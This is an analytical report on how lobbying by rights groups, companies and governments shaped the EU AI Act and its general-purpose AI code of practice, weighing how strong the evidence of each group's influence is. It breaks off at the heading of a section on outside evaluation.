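In *What Survives Legalisation?*, a master's thesis at Leiden University, Lake (2026) compared 2020 submissions with the final Act. Ideas that groups had expressed as workable rules, for instance on oversight or administrative responsibility, survived more visibly than broad claims about values or strategy. Lake attributes this to the demands of legal drafting and makes no claim about which groups had influence. If Lake is right, a request may have succeeded partly because it was easy to turn into law.

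### The rights coalition's five demands

The Commission published its proposal in April 2021. That November, 114 civil society organisations asked Parliament and the Council to change it. European Digital Rights, a network of digital-rights groups, drafted their statement, *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* (2021), with nine other organisations, including Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and the European Disability Forum.

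The coalition updated its demands when trilogues began in mid-2023, in Access Now's *civil society statement on fundamental rights in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. On 3 April 2024 it gave its assessment of the near-final text, which eleven campaigners wrote together. Amnesty International's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024) and AlgorithmWatch's document of the same name are copies of that assessment, so they count as one opinion.

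The table follows five of the demands through the drafts. "Partly granted" means the final Act contains what the coalition asked for, but with exceptions or for fewer organisations.

| Demand | Commission, April 2021 | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act, 2024 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental rights impact assessments by deployers | None | None | For all Annex III systems except critical infrastructure | For public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or life and health insurance | Partly granted |
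| A public register of where high-risk systems are used | Providers register systems, but deployers don't register their use | Certain public bodies also register | Public bodies and the largest digital platforms also register | Public bodies also register, but police and migration entries are secret | Partly granted |
| Remedies for affected people | None | Complaints to a national authority | Complaints, explanations and access to a court | Complaints and explanations | Partly granted |
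| A full ban on biometric identification in public, and related bans | Ban on live use by police, with three exceptions | Same ban, with revised exceptions | Ban on live use by anyone, without exceptions, plus several new bans | Ban on live use by police, with exceptions, plus narrower new bans | Partly granted, but the full ban refused |
| No self-exemption from the high-risk list | No exemption | Exemption if the output is "purely accessory" | Exemption if there is no significant risk, after notice to the authority | Provider decides, under four conditions | Refused |

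### Did the coalition win the impact assessments?

The Commission's proposal put most duties on providers. The coalition argued that a provider can't foresee all of a system's effects, because much of the danger depends on who uses the system and whom they use it on. It therefore wanted every deployer to identify the people a high-risk system was likely to affect and assess the impact on their rights before using it. By 2023 it also wanted deployers to publish the results and involve civil society and affected people in the assessment.

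Parliament included the duty in its position, and the final Act kept a narrower version that leaves out most private employers. The coalition said that late in the talks, negotiators dropped the requirement to involve outsiders. It also complained that deployers must list the risks but have no explicit duty to judge whether they are acceptable under fundamental rights law, or to prevent them where possible. Deployers need only describe what they will do once harm occurs.

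Even so, the coalition wrote that it had "successfully convinced EU institutions of the need for" these assessments. The order of events fits that claim, since the coalition made its request a year and a half before Parliament voted, and the duty was missing from both the Commission's proposal and the Council's position. Some of the Act's wording is also close to the coalition's. In 2021 the coalition asked deployers to designate "the categories of individuals and groups likely to be impacted", and Article 27 of the Act requires them to describe the categories of people and groups "likely to be affected".

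The European AI & Society Fund's *Making the AI Act work* (2023) credits civil-society organisations with meeting members of Parliament and "drafting key provisions" of the Act. But it doesn't identify those provisions, and it is hardly independent, because the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which had signed the coalition's 2021 statement, wrote it for a fund that supports such work.

Before the coalition asked for fundamental rights impact assessments, the Commission's own expert group on AI had recommended them in 2019, and the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights had suggested in 2020 that lawmakers consider making them mandatory. Privacy law already required a similar exercise for risky uses of personal data, so the drafters had a model to copy. The request was also for a defined procedure with a named person responsible, a kind that Lake found more likely to survive. Some companies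 also wanted duties shifted to deployers. The Confederation of Industry of the Czech Republic's *Open letter on the proposed regulation of artificial intelligence* (2022) recommended this because deployers know best whether their use is high-risk, though it did not ask for rights assessments.

There is therefore moderate evidence that the coalition helped get the duty into Parliament's position, but only weak evidence that it convinced "EU institutions" in the plural. Nothing in the drafts shows why the Council gave way, and it may have conceded this duty in exchange for something it cared about more. Shortly before the deal, campaigners had described the result more cautiously, in terms that fit the drafts better. In a letter quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU civil society organisations urge European Parliament to stand strong*, they listed the assessments among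 the "key achievements of the Parliament position".

### The register and the remedies

The Commission had proposed a public database of high-risk systems in which only providers would have to register. The coalition pointed out that the database would therefore not show who was using a system, where, or for what purpose. It wanted deployers to register each use, along with the results of their impact assessment.

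The coalition says that it "successfully persuaded decision-makers" to put transparency duties on deployers as well. The Council acted on this before Parliament did. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), which governments endorsed that December, required certain public bodies to register their use of high-risk systems. The coalition had addressed its statement to the Council and to national governments, so it may have influenced this requirement. The evidence for that is weak, because no document shows it and the governments chose a much smaller duty than the coalition wanted.

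The final Act left private deployers out of the register. The coalition thought the register's major shortcoming was its closed section for police, migration and border authorities, which also supply less information. It argued that these authorities can do the most damage to people's rights and that outsiders can't check which AI systems they use.

The proposal gave affected people no rights of their own. The coalition asked for a right not to be subject to systems that break the rules, a right to an explanation, a right to an effective remedy, and a way for public-interest groups to lodge complaints that would trigger an investigation. The Council added a right to complain to the national authority, and Parliament added a right to an explanation and access to a court. The final Act includes the right to complain and the right to an explanation.

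Organisations can also lodge complaints under the Act, as they could under the Council's version, although the coalition wrote that the Act lacked any "ability for public interest organisations to lodge complaints with national supervisory authorities". The coalition failed to get a guarantee that a complaint leads to an investigation, or a right for organisations to represent the people affected.

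### Biometric identification

Remote biometric identification means recognising people at a distance, usually by their faces. The Commission proposed to ban the police from doing this in real time in public places, with three exceptions: searching for specific victims such as missing children, preventing a terrorist attack or another imminent threat to life, and finding suspects in serious crimes. The coalition wanted no exceptions. It also wanted the ban to cover private users and searches of recorded footage, because it considered those searches just as harmful.

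The European Parliament gave it most of this. Parliament deleted the three exceptions and extended the ban to everyone. It allowed searches of recorded footage only with judicial authorisation and only for a serious crime that had already happened. It also added bans on:

- predicting crime by profiling people
- sorting people by sensitive traits
- building face databases by scraping images from the internet or security cameras
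- inferring emotions in policing, border control, workplaces and schools

The European Parliament adopted the whole position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to its record of the procedure, *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

The governments in the Council wanted fewer restrictions on police use of AI. They kept exceptions for live identification and added a national-security exclusion to the Act, which the Czech presidency said a "vast majority" of them strongly supported. The final compromise mostly followed their position. It restored the exceptions, kept searches of recorded footage legal subject to conditions, and limited the ban on inferring emotions to workplaces and schools.

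The coalition called the partial bans "an important signal" but said their loopholes could make things worse by suggesting that some forms of mass surveillance are legitimate. It also argued that the Act prepares the way for some live uses of facial recognition to become legal in the EU for the first time.

Iwańska and colleagues call the bans a major win for civil society, a claim that depends on what Parliament added to the Commission's list. Three of the four additions above, all except the ban on scraping, match bans that the coalition requested in 2021. But the EU's two data-protection bodies had published their own opinion on the proposal in June of that year, five months before the coalition's statement, and according to the campaigners' letter, these bodies called for "precisely these prohibitions". The effort is fairly described as a joint push, with moderate evidence that the coalition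 contributed to Parliament's version. Iwańska also co-wrote the coalition's verdict, which is much less positive about the same bans.

Among its other requests, the coalition got accessibility requirements for people with disabilities, though only for high-risk systems, and a duty on providers of general-purpose models to document their energy use. It did not get the national-security exclusion removed or stop EU companies from exporting systems that are banned in the EU.

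### How the Article 6(3) exemption got in

The Commission's proposal classified every system with a use listed in Annex III as high-risk and had no provision for self-exemption, so the coalition's 2021 statement did not mention it. The coalition asked for more uses to be added to the list.

The exemption first appears in the Council's papers. In June 2022 the Czech government, which was about to take over the presidency, wrote the Council of the EU's *Options paper for the policy orientation debate on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022). It reported that some member states, which it did not name, feared that Annex III would capture systems unlikely to do serious harm. It offered governments three options:

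- keep the classification rule, and perhaps shorten the list of uses or word it more precisely
- add general criteria for significant risk, which providers would apply to their own systems
- look at the system's output, so that a system that decides by itself is always high-risk, but one that only informs a person is high-risk if its output matters enough to the decision

For the last option, the Czech government suggested borrowing from guidance on medical software, which already distinguishes systems by how significant their information is.

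The presidency's next draft exempted systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision and left the Commission to specify what that meant, according to Agence Europe's *Czech Presidency of EU Council wants to review European Commission's powers*.

Estonia objected in October 2022, in the Council of the EU's *Member State comments on first part of third compromise proposal on AIA*. It agreed that Annex III needed limits, so that a tool that corrects the grammar in a university's admission letters, for example, would not count as high-risk. But it said some of the worst cases so far involved systems that only advised a human decision-maker. It also argued that a provider can't know in advance how much weight its customers will give the output. Providers might be tempted to write into their contracts that customers may use the system only in an "accessory" way, and so escape their duties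 however customers actually used it. Estonia preferred an explicit list of exempt uses that the Commission could update.

The Confederation of Industry of the Czech Republic thought the exemption was too small. In November 2022 it wrote to three Czech ministers that almost any influence on a human decision might still make a system high-risk. It wanted the label only for output that "significantly determines what a person does or decides", and only where there was also a material risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It argued mainly that adequate human oversight is enough to prevent significant harm. Estonia's point about advisory systems directly counters this argument, since a person was already making the decision in the cases Estonia had in mind.

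On 18 November the member states' ambassadors unanimously agreed to send the text to ministers, so Estonia went along with it despite its objections. Later that month BusinessEurope (2022), the main European employers' federation, praised the Council's work on high-risk classification but was still "gravely troubled" by the Act's overall direction.

Parliament then wrote its own filter, which required a provider that saw no significant risk in its system to notify the national authority, which had three months to object. By the time trilogues began, both Parliament and the Council wanted some exemption, and the coalition was asking them to return to the Commission's original rule. The coalition argued that companies would decide "without accountability or oversight" whether the law applied to them, that large companies would have an incentive to under-classify their systems, and that authorities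 would struggle to enforce the rules consistently.

Parliament's lawyers supported part of this argument. In an opinion the press reported in October 2023, they criticised the draft exemptions for leaving too much to providers' judgement and warned of legal uncertainty.

The negotiators kept the exemption but replaced the "purely accessory" test with four conditions. They barred systems that profile people from the exemption and required providers to register exempt systems, a duty that came under attack again in 2026. They also dropped Parliament's proposed advance check by the authority. Most of the critics got part of what they wanted. Estonia had suggested an explicit list, and the condition for improving finished work would cover its grammar tool. Industry got a test based on whether a system "materially" influences a decision, which is easier to pass than "purely accessory". The coalition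 had asked for the exemption to be deleted and instead got the profiling rule, which addresses some of its concerns.

In its verdict the coalition blamed the exemption on "heavy industry lobbying", but the evidence for this is thinner than for its claim about impact assessments. The presidency had circulated the idea five months before the Czech confederation's letter, so the letter can't have prompted it, although the confederation mentions sending earlier comments. Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* describes technology companies lobbying the Commission for "self-assessments of high-risk AI systems" while the proposal was being drafted. But that could mean letting companies check their own compliance rather than letting them decide whether the rules apply. The Observatory is also a campaign group that signed the coalition's 2023 statement.

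Industry clearly wanted an exemption, and its lobbying may well have been decisive, but the evidence that it was decisive is weak so far. Stronger evidence would have to date from before June 2022, such as letters between companies and the governments that first complained about Annex III.

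## The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, 2021 to 2023

The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by their intended purpose, so it set no specific duties for developers of large language models, which other companies might build into a hiring tool or almost anything else. The final Act has a chapter on such models.

The table shows how the rules changed from draft to draft. Its main source is *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI* (Wang, 2025), a Peking University undergraduate thesis that traces the drafts and the lobbying over them.

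| Date | Draft | Treatment of general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposal | No specific duties |
| November 2021 | Council, Slovenian presidency | Outside the Act unless someone gives it a use that the Act covers |
| May and June 2022 | Council, French presidency | Some of the high-risk duties, unless the provider rules out high-risk uses |
| December 2022 | Council's agreed position | Same principle, but the Commission works out the duties later |
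| June 2023 | Parliament's position | Detailed duties for "foundation models", without that exemption |
| November 2023 | Joint paper by France, Germany and Italy | Codes of conduct only |
| December 2023 | Final deal | Basic duties for nearly all models, extra duties for the most powerful |

### From exclusion to a French draft

The Slovenian presidency added language on general-purpose AI to the draft Act to exclude these systems from its scope. Under its recital, reproduced in Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), they "should not be considered as having an intended purpose". A company that used one for a high-risk purpose would have to meet the Act's obligations itself.

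The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, had been asking for the opposite since 2021. In the Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), published that May, it offered lawmakers draft articles. It argued that developers, mostly large American or Chinese companies, understand their systems best, while the small European firms that build on them can't see the full range of risks. It also warned that one flaw could spread to hundreds of products. Its draft would have made developers:

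- meet the Act's standard for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in full, and the other high-risk requirements as far as possible
- assess how people might foreseeably misuse the system
- register the system in the EU database
- have an outside assessor check their quality management and documentation before release

In the middle of the same month, the French presidency deleted the Slovenian exclusion and placed duties on general-purpose systems "which may be used as high risk AI systems" (Open Future, *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope*, 2022). The Future of Life Institute (FLI) announced this under the headline "France backs major FLI position". *FLI May 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022) reports that the French text required accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and a risk-management system.

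The institute's request came before the French text and partly matches it, but there is little evidence that it influenced the text. The institute had held a workshop on the subject shortly before, but for parliamentary assistants, who don't draft Council texts. Its paper mentions that several governments had already commented on the Slovenian article and that the French were considering moving it to Article 4a. That plan also explains why the institute and the presidency gave their new articles the same numbers.

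The evidence that the institute influenced France is weak. The shared wording also proves little, because the institute's definition repeats the Slovenian recital almost word for word. The two drafts differ significantly in scope, since the institute wanted to cover systems with "multiple intended and unintended purposes", while the text from the Council of the EU (2022) covered functions "intended by the provider". The French also added an exemption for providers that ruled out high-risk uses, which the institute later attacked as a loophole.

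### What companies asked for in 2022

Google met Commission officials that June. Wang reports that the company was willing to document its models and inform its customers, but objected to putting most of the burden on developers. It wanted exemptions for open-source and research models. In July it called some of the high-risk requirements unworkable for general-purpose systems.

OpenAI first met with the Commission in Brussels that same month. According to the official record, OpenAI's staff "were concerned that general purpose AI systems would be included as high-risk". In September the company sent Commission and Council officials a seven-page white paper. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), a TIME article based on freedom-of-information requests, made the white paper public the following year.

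One of OpenAI's requests was to change the French exemption, which let a provider escape the duties by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, unless it had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". OpenAI pointed out that this rewarded providers for not studying misuse, since studying it would give them reasons to expect it. It proposed exempting providers that excluded high-risk uses, periodically assessed the possibility of misuse and took reasonable measures against it. OpenAI also believed it already qualified for the exemption.

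The company also wanted Parliament's negotiators to drop a proposed Annex III entry for systems whose text could "falsely appear to a person to be human generated". It feared the entry would make GPT-3 and the image generator DALL·E high-risk by definition, and preferred to rely on the Act's labelling rules.

Perrigo judged the effort an apparent success, since Parliament's June 2023 text contained neither that entry nor a presumption that general-purpose systems are high-risk. (TIME calls this the "final text", but it was only Parliament's negotiating position.) Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights told TIME that "they got what they asked for". There are reasons to doubt that OpenAI caused it:

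- Google and Microsoft also opposed high-risk status for general-purpose systems.
- TIME names Commission and Council officials as the recipients of the white paper, but it was Parliament that dropped the Annex III entry.
- Daniel Leufer of Access Now linked the paper to a new exemption for systems that merely assist human decisions. The Czech government had circulated that idea in June 2022, three months before OpenAI sent the paper.
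- Parliament deleted the exemption for providers that ruled out high-risk uses, so OpenAI's one piece of replacement wording had nothing left to amend.

The match on the Annex III entry is specific enough to be some evidence of influence, but the evidence is weak because there is no known route to the members who removed the entry.

### How the Council postponed the decision

The Czech presidency kept general-purpose systems in the Act but left the Commission to decide later, in an implementing act, how the high-risk requirements should apply to them. The Commission would first have to study the likely effects and technical feasibility, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *A new approach to regulating AI* (2022). Wang dates this change to late September 2022 and says the Commission would have had 18 months from the Act's entry into force.

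Much of the best-known lobbying came after that. In October the US government warned that risk-management duties for all providers would be "very burdensome, technically difficult and in some cases impossible", as quoted in Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022). Wang reports that in November Microsoft and 22 other companies and research bodies asked the Czechs to delete the separate chapter. BusinessEurope complained that broad regulation of these systems "defies the logic of the risk-based approach".

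None of these can have prompted the postponement, and none got the chapter removed. Google's and OpenAI's meetings in June were early enough to have influenced the decision. But postponement was also an easy way for governments that disagreed to reach a common position, and the surviving evidence doesn't show whether the meetings or the need for agreement mattered more.

### Parliament after ChatGPT

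OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) reports that its popularity surprised EU legislators. Parliament's lead negotiators had not yet decided what to do about general-purpose AI. In December they left it out of the high-risk categories and noted that they would deal with it separately. By March 2023 they were proposing duties for its providers.

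In April a group of researchers published a policy brief urging them to go further. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute led it, along with Timnit Gebru, Alex Hanna and others. The AI Now Institute's *GPAI Is High Risk, Should Not Be Excluded From EU AI Act* summarises their argument that the category is broad, that its risks are serious, and that the law should cover a spectrum of technologies. The brief had 57 signatories, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *AI Experts Say GPAI Poses Serious Risk*. Kak wanted the Act to set a precedent for treating these models as high-risk and for regulating them "throughout the product life cycle", so that both developers and their customers would have duties.

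Parliament adopted its position on 14 June. It used the term "foundation model", which came from Stanford researchers and means a model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted by others to many tasks. Wang counts 16 provisions on foundation models and three on general-purpose AI. Providers of foundation models, including open-source ones, would have to test for risks and reduce them, control the quality of their data and write extensive documentation. Those whose models generate text or images would also have to disclose their use of copyrighted training data.

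The researchers got the duties on developers that they wanted, but not the high-risk label. Their brief appeared too late to have started Parliament's work on the subject, though it may have strengthened that work.

Wang interprets the vote as Parliament refusing to give in to the technology companies and making the rules stricter, while Perrigo interprets it as a win for OpenAI, which told TIME that it had supported a separate category for foundation models. Both readings are defensible, depending on the alternative used for comparison. The duties Parliament adopted were heavier than the Council's postponed ones but lighter than those of full high-risk status.

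The Future of Life Institute was only partly satisfied. Brakel and Uuk (2023), in *FLI Position Paper*, welcomed Parliament's duties but wanted them to cover all general-purpose systems. They feared that a special category would tempt developers to keep European firms from building on their systems, simply to stay out of it. They also wanted:

- outside assessment before release
- "know your customer" checks, in which a developer monitors how its business customers use the system
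- no exemption for providers that merely rule out high-risk uses
- duties in the Act itself, without waiting for an implementing act
- a new EU agency for AI

The Future Society, another non-profit that works on AI policy, also favoured binding duties, in tiers that rose with a model's capabilities.

### Resistance from three capitals

Trilogues began that summer. By then the large American companies were arguing more about which models to regulate, and how, than about whether to regulate them. Wang reports that in October Microsoft suggested using computing power to separate "advanced" foundation models from the rest. It accepted documentation duties but opposed publishing a summary of copyrighted training data. Meta also opposed the summary, arguing that the Act was the wrong place to manage copyright. Google doubted that anyone could yet draw sensible lines between tiers of models.

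European companies objected more strongly. In June more than 150 executives signed an open letter warning that Parliament's text would impose disproportionate costs on developers and drive investment abroad. One of its initiators was Cédric O, a former French minister who had become the main lobbyist of Mistral AI, a Paris start-up founded that April. As a minister in 2022, he had told a conference, "As far as I'm concerned, we need more regulation."

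Mistral and the German start-up Aleph Alpha both wanted the EU to regulate applications of AI but not the underlying models. Both had unusual access to their own governments. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) reports that Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, and that its founder, Jonas Andrulis, attended a cabinet retreat in August. President Macron invited Mistral and Dust, another French start-up, to dinner. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, later wrote that he had been able to "say something one week" and see the state make an announcement based on it the next.

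French, German and Italian ministers met technology companies in October. The German economy minister, Robert Habeck, then called for "an innovation-friendly regulation on AI, including general purpose AI". On 9 November officials from the three countries told a Council working group that they opposed any binding rules for foundation models. Ten days later their governments published a joint paper that instead proposed codes of conduct and "model cards", short public descriptions of what a model can do and where it fails. Parliament would not accept a law without binding duties, and the talks came close to collapse.

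There is moderate evidence that the start-ups helped produce this position. They made the request first, had direct access to the decision-makers, and wanted the same unusual division between models and applications that the governments adopted. Polu's account supports the claim for France, but he wrote it in June, five months before the joint paper, and does not identify the announcement.

The main rival explanation is that the governments wanted national AI champions anyway. In April 2023, before the meetings with Aleph Alpha began, an internal memo at the German economy ministry recommended making the ministry more "visible" in AI. A government looking for a champion might invite a start-up to dinner because it already agreed with the company.

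### The December deal

The Commission tried to break the deadlock with a tiered compromise, under which all providers would have some duties and providers of "high-impact" models would have more. The negotiators' draft of 6 December, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), shows changes from an earlier "Commission compromise proposal v2", so the Commission was doing much of the drafting.

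Wang reports that the Commission's November version set the threshold for the upper tier at 10²⁶ operations, and that negotiators lowered it to 10²⁵ in the final talks. This made the rule stricter, since a model needed only a tenth as much training compute to fall under it. Corporate Europe Observatory complained that GPT-4 was the only model above the threshold at the time.

Microsoft had asked for a computing threshold in October, but the original figure may well have come from the US executive order issued at the end of that month. The Centre for Future Generations' *EU AI Act* notes that the order used 10²⁶.

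The table compares the main requests with the final Act.

| Who asked | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| France, Germany and Italy | Codes of conduct instead of binding duties | Refused, though providers can use a code of practice to show that they comply |
| Mistral and Aleph Alpha | Rules for applications only | Refused |
| Microsoft | A computing threshold for the most advanced models | Granted |
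| Microsoft, Meta and Mistral | No duty to disclose training data | Refused: providers must publish a summary |
| Google, Mistral and others | Lighter rules for open-source models | Partly granted |
| Future of Life Institute | Duties in the Act itself | Granted |
| Future of Life Institute | No exemption for ruling out high-risk uses | Granted |
| Future of Life Institute | Outside assessment and customer checks | Refused |
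| AI Now Institute and co-signatories | High-risk status | Refused |

The open-source compromise is already visible in the draft of 6 December, which has much the same partial exemption as the final Act.

The final definition of a general-purpose model, which covers models that can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", also resembles one of the institute's requests. Brakel and Uuk had proposed "a wide range of distinct and downstream tasks" and called the word "distinct" crucial. But Parliament's text already had "distinctive tasks", and Brakel and Uuk described their own definition as a combination of the Council's and Parliament's. *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin, 2023) had also compared ways to define these systems in June 2023.

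The change to the wording on training data is a better sign of the institute's influence. The institute had objected to Parliament's requirement that a foundation model be trained on "broad data at scale", because future developers might train models in simulated environments instead. The final definition mentions large-scale data only as an example. Others may have asked for the same change, so this is at best moderate evidence that the institute influenced a detail.

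### Counting the meetings

The claim that companies captured the process rests partly on counts of meetings. Shortly before the deal, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory reported that 86 per cent of high-level Commission officials' meetings in 2023 had been with corporate interests. In March 2024 it put the 2023 share at 78 per cent.

Neither publication explains the difference. Timing is probably part of it, because the earlier count can't have covered the whole year. But if it covered ten months and meetings took place at a steady rate, the corporate share would have had to drop to about 38 per cent in the last two months to bring the yearly figure down to 78. That would be a steep fall, so the group may also have counted different things. The earlier release was about the AI Act, while the later figure covers meetings on AI in general. In a joint press release, Corporate Europe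 Observatory (2024) and two other watchdogs added to the confusion by describing the 78 per cent as the share of senior officials who had met industry.

The group put the corporate share of meetings with members of Parliament at 66 per cent. Using Parliament's public records as well as the group's report, Wang gives a total of 287 meetings on the Act in 2023, about two-thirds of them with companies and trade associations. March was the busiest month, with 67 meetings, only about a tenth of them with civil-society groups.

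These figures record who met with officials, but not whether the meetings changed an official's mind. Three months after the March peak, Parliament adopted the most demanding draft of the negotiation. Mistral, which many observers credit with the greatest influence, had three recorded meetings with members of Parliament, compared with OpenAI's seven. The Brussels counts also leave out meetings with national governments, where Mistral and Aleph Alpha did most of their lobbying.

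### Which explanation fits?

General-purpose AI entered the Act before ChatGPT was released. The French draft came out six months earlier, and the Council's ambassadors approved their text on 18 November 2022, twelve days before the release. ChatGPT therefore can't explain why general-purpose AI was included, but it better explains why members of Parliament went from setting the subject aside to writing a detailed set of duties within about six months. The technology was constantly in the news at the time, and Italy had temporarily blocked ChatGPT over privacy. ChatGPT also made it harder for governments to agree to a law that left such systems out, although three governments tried to exclude them.

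Advocacy by the Future of Life Institute plausibly helped bring about the Act's duties for developers, but the evidence for this is weak. The institute was asking for such duties before any official draft contained them, and it supplied arguments that lawmakers could use once they wanted to act. However, some of those arguments also came from ALLAI, a group that works on responsible AI, and Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had proposed a version of the same rule. The institute's more demanding requests, such as outside assessment, failed.

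Wang favours company pressure through national capitals as the explanation. The thesis combines process tracing with a comparison of three possible reasons why small European firms might have succeeded where large American ones failed. Wang finds support for one of them, that the European firms had exclusive access to their own governments. Their arguments don't explain the result, since both groups warned about European competitiveness. Wang thinks officials may also have trusted the local firms more, but concedes that the evidence is indirect.

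American companies lobbied heavily until June 2023, while Parliament's text got stricter. The text got weaker after that, once Mistral and Aleph Alpha became active. This timing is consistent with the two companies having influenced the text, but Parliament also started negotiating with the Council in June. The Council had wanted to postpone the duties, so any compromise was likely to be softer than Parliament's opening position, even without Mistral's lobbying.

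The claim of exclusive access is also doubtful. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that the heads of Google, Microsoft and OpenAI met European heads of state that year. Wang found few records of American companies lobbying national governments, but such meetings often leave no public record.

Wang acknowledges that EU disclosure rules left gaps in the documents and weak links in the causal chain. The thesis's three hypotheses all concern companies, so it does not test whether experts or campaigners made a difference. It also wrongly describes the threshold as operations per second, when the Act counts total operations, and presents a Google executive's speech from April 2022 as a reaction to the French draft of that June.

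There is therefore moderate evidence that pressure through the capitals helped soften the rules. It does not explain why the rules exist, since the start-ups and the three governments had asked for no binding duties on models at all and lost that argument. They still seem to have been content with the result. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the final Act "perfectly manageable for us", and Andrulis credited "a lot of work" with improving it "on the finish line". The three governments had wanted codes instead of a law, and the Act kept codes as a way to comply with it. Companies and campaigners were soon arguing over what the code of practice should contain.

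## The EU code of practice and technical standards, 2024 to 2026

The AI Act doesn't list the systemic risks that model providers must assess, and its rules for high-risk systems leave similar gaps. Somebody had to fill them after the Act passed, so a group that had lost an argument in trilogue could make it again to different people. The Future of Life Institute, for instance, had failed to get outside assessment of models into the Act, but could now ask for it in the code of practice.

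Iwańska and colleagues urged campaigners to take this second chance and draw up their own list of the systemic risks of general-purpose models. They warned that companies would use the same chance to "slacken rules and widen loopholes". Companies had new leverage because the code is voluntary and they could threaten not to sign.

### Who wrote the code

The European Commission (2024) invited companies, civil-society organisations, copyright holders and academics to apply by 25 August 2024 to help draft the code. Those it accepted joined an online plenary with four working groups, on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and company governance. The Commission says nearly 1,000 people attended the first plenary. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German watchdog LobbyControl, puts the number of approved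 organisations at nearly 400.

Thirteen independent experts drafted the code, five as chairs and eight as vice-chairs. The AI Office selected them, partly because they had no financial interest in the outcome. They included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who warns publicly about the dangers of advanced AI, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Another, Markus Anderljung, came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a non-profit research organisation. The drafters could therefore bring academic and non-profit ideas about AI safety into the text without anyone lobbying for them.

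The experts had to read 427 submissions to an opening consultation and 354 responses to a survey on the first draft, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). The second draft came out on 19 December, three weeks after comments on the first had closed.

| Date | Draft | Form |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | First | 22 broad measures, with many open questions |
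| December 2024 | Second | 21 commitments, many with performance indicators |
| March 2025 | Third | 18 commitments, no performance indicators |
| July 2025 | Final | 12 commitments in three chapters: transparency, copyright, and safety and security |

The number of commitments is a poor measure of how demanding each draft was, since the experts merged many of them. The loss of the indicators probably mattered more. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) replaced them all with sharper reporting commitments. One indicator in the second draft would have given independent assessors access to a released model within 30 days of asking, which an outsider could easily have checked.

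### The list of systemic risks

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) listed six risks that every signatory would have to examine, including discrimination.

| Draft | Risks that signatories must treat as systemic | Treatment of discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| First | Cyber attacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; discrimination | "Large-scale illegal discrimination of individuals, communities, or societies" |
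| Second | Cyber attacks; the same weapons; harmful manipulation; discrimination; loss of human oversight, which now included automated AI research | Only "risks from model propensities causing large-scale illegal discrimination", and not deliberate misuse |
| Third | Cyber attacks; the same weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Moved to a list of risks "for potential consideration" |
| Final | The same four | Not one of the four, but providers must consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for further systemic risks |

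Rights groups wanted the code to cover discrimination more broadly, but the opposite happened. In December 2024 the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT 2024) asked the experts drafting the code to broaden the entry on discrimination and called the "large-scale" qualifier unnecessary. It thought they were giving too much weight to theoretical catastrophes and too little to documented bias. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, similarly warned that the draft's priorities could leave better-evidenced risks short of resources, and asked the experts to rethink their whole approach to systemic risk.

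Google and Microsoft wanted discrimination moved to the optional list, and the third draft moved it there. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained papers that the two companies had sent to member states and found that they made this request in identical wording.

The companies made a quite specific request before the change, and both had access to the drafters through workshops with the chairs. This is moderate evidence that they influenced the decision. The main alternative explanation is that the drafters were following the Act, which ties systemic risk to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, whereas a weak model can discriminate as much as a strong one. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) blamed a narrow reading of the Act's definition and pointed out that the recitals mention harmful bias and discrimination. But the second draft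 had already put the "high-impact" test first among its criteria for choosing risks, so the drafters may have been moving towards the narrow reading before the companies made their request.

One failed request also suggests that companies could not simply dictate the list. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an unsigned paper in the German lobby register, called for harmful manipulation to be made optional too, because it depends on how a model is deployed, but manipulation stayed on the list.

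The first draft already split risks into mandatory and optional ones, although Corporate Europe Observatory says that the second draft introduced the split. The second draft was slightly stricter on this point because it made signatories commit to considering the additional risks, while the first said only that they "may identify further systemic risks".

After the third draft, civil-society organisations protested in an open letter, and eight current and former members of the European Parliament expressed "great concern" in a letter to the Commission. The final text restored some of what rights groups had lost. It requires providers to compile a list of possible systemic risks from five types, including risks to fundamental rights (ALLAI, 2025). Each provider still judges whether any of these risks is systemic for its own model. The timing suggests that the protests helped, but the evidence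 is weak.

Loss of control and weapons, the main concerns of groups that work on catastrophic risk, stayed on the list throughout. The groups collectively called "civil society" therefore had mixed results. Iwańska and colleagues had warned that groups focused on "existential" harms were distracting policymakers from present ones.

### Outside evaluation

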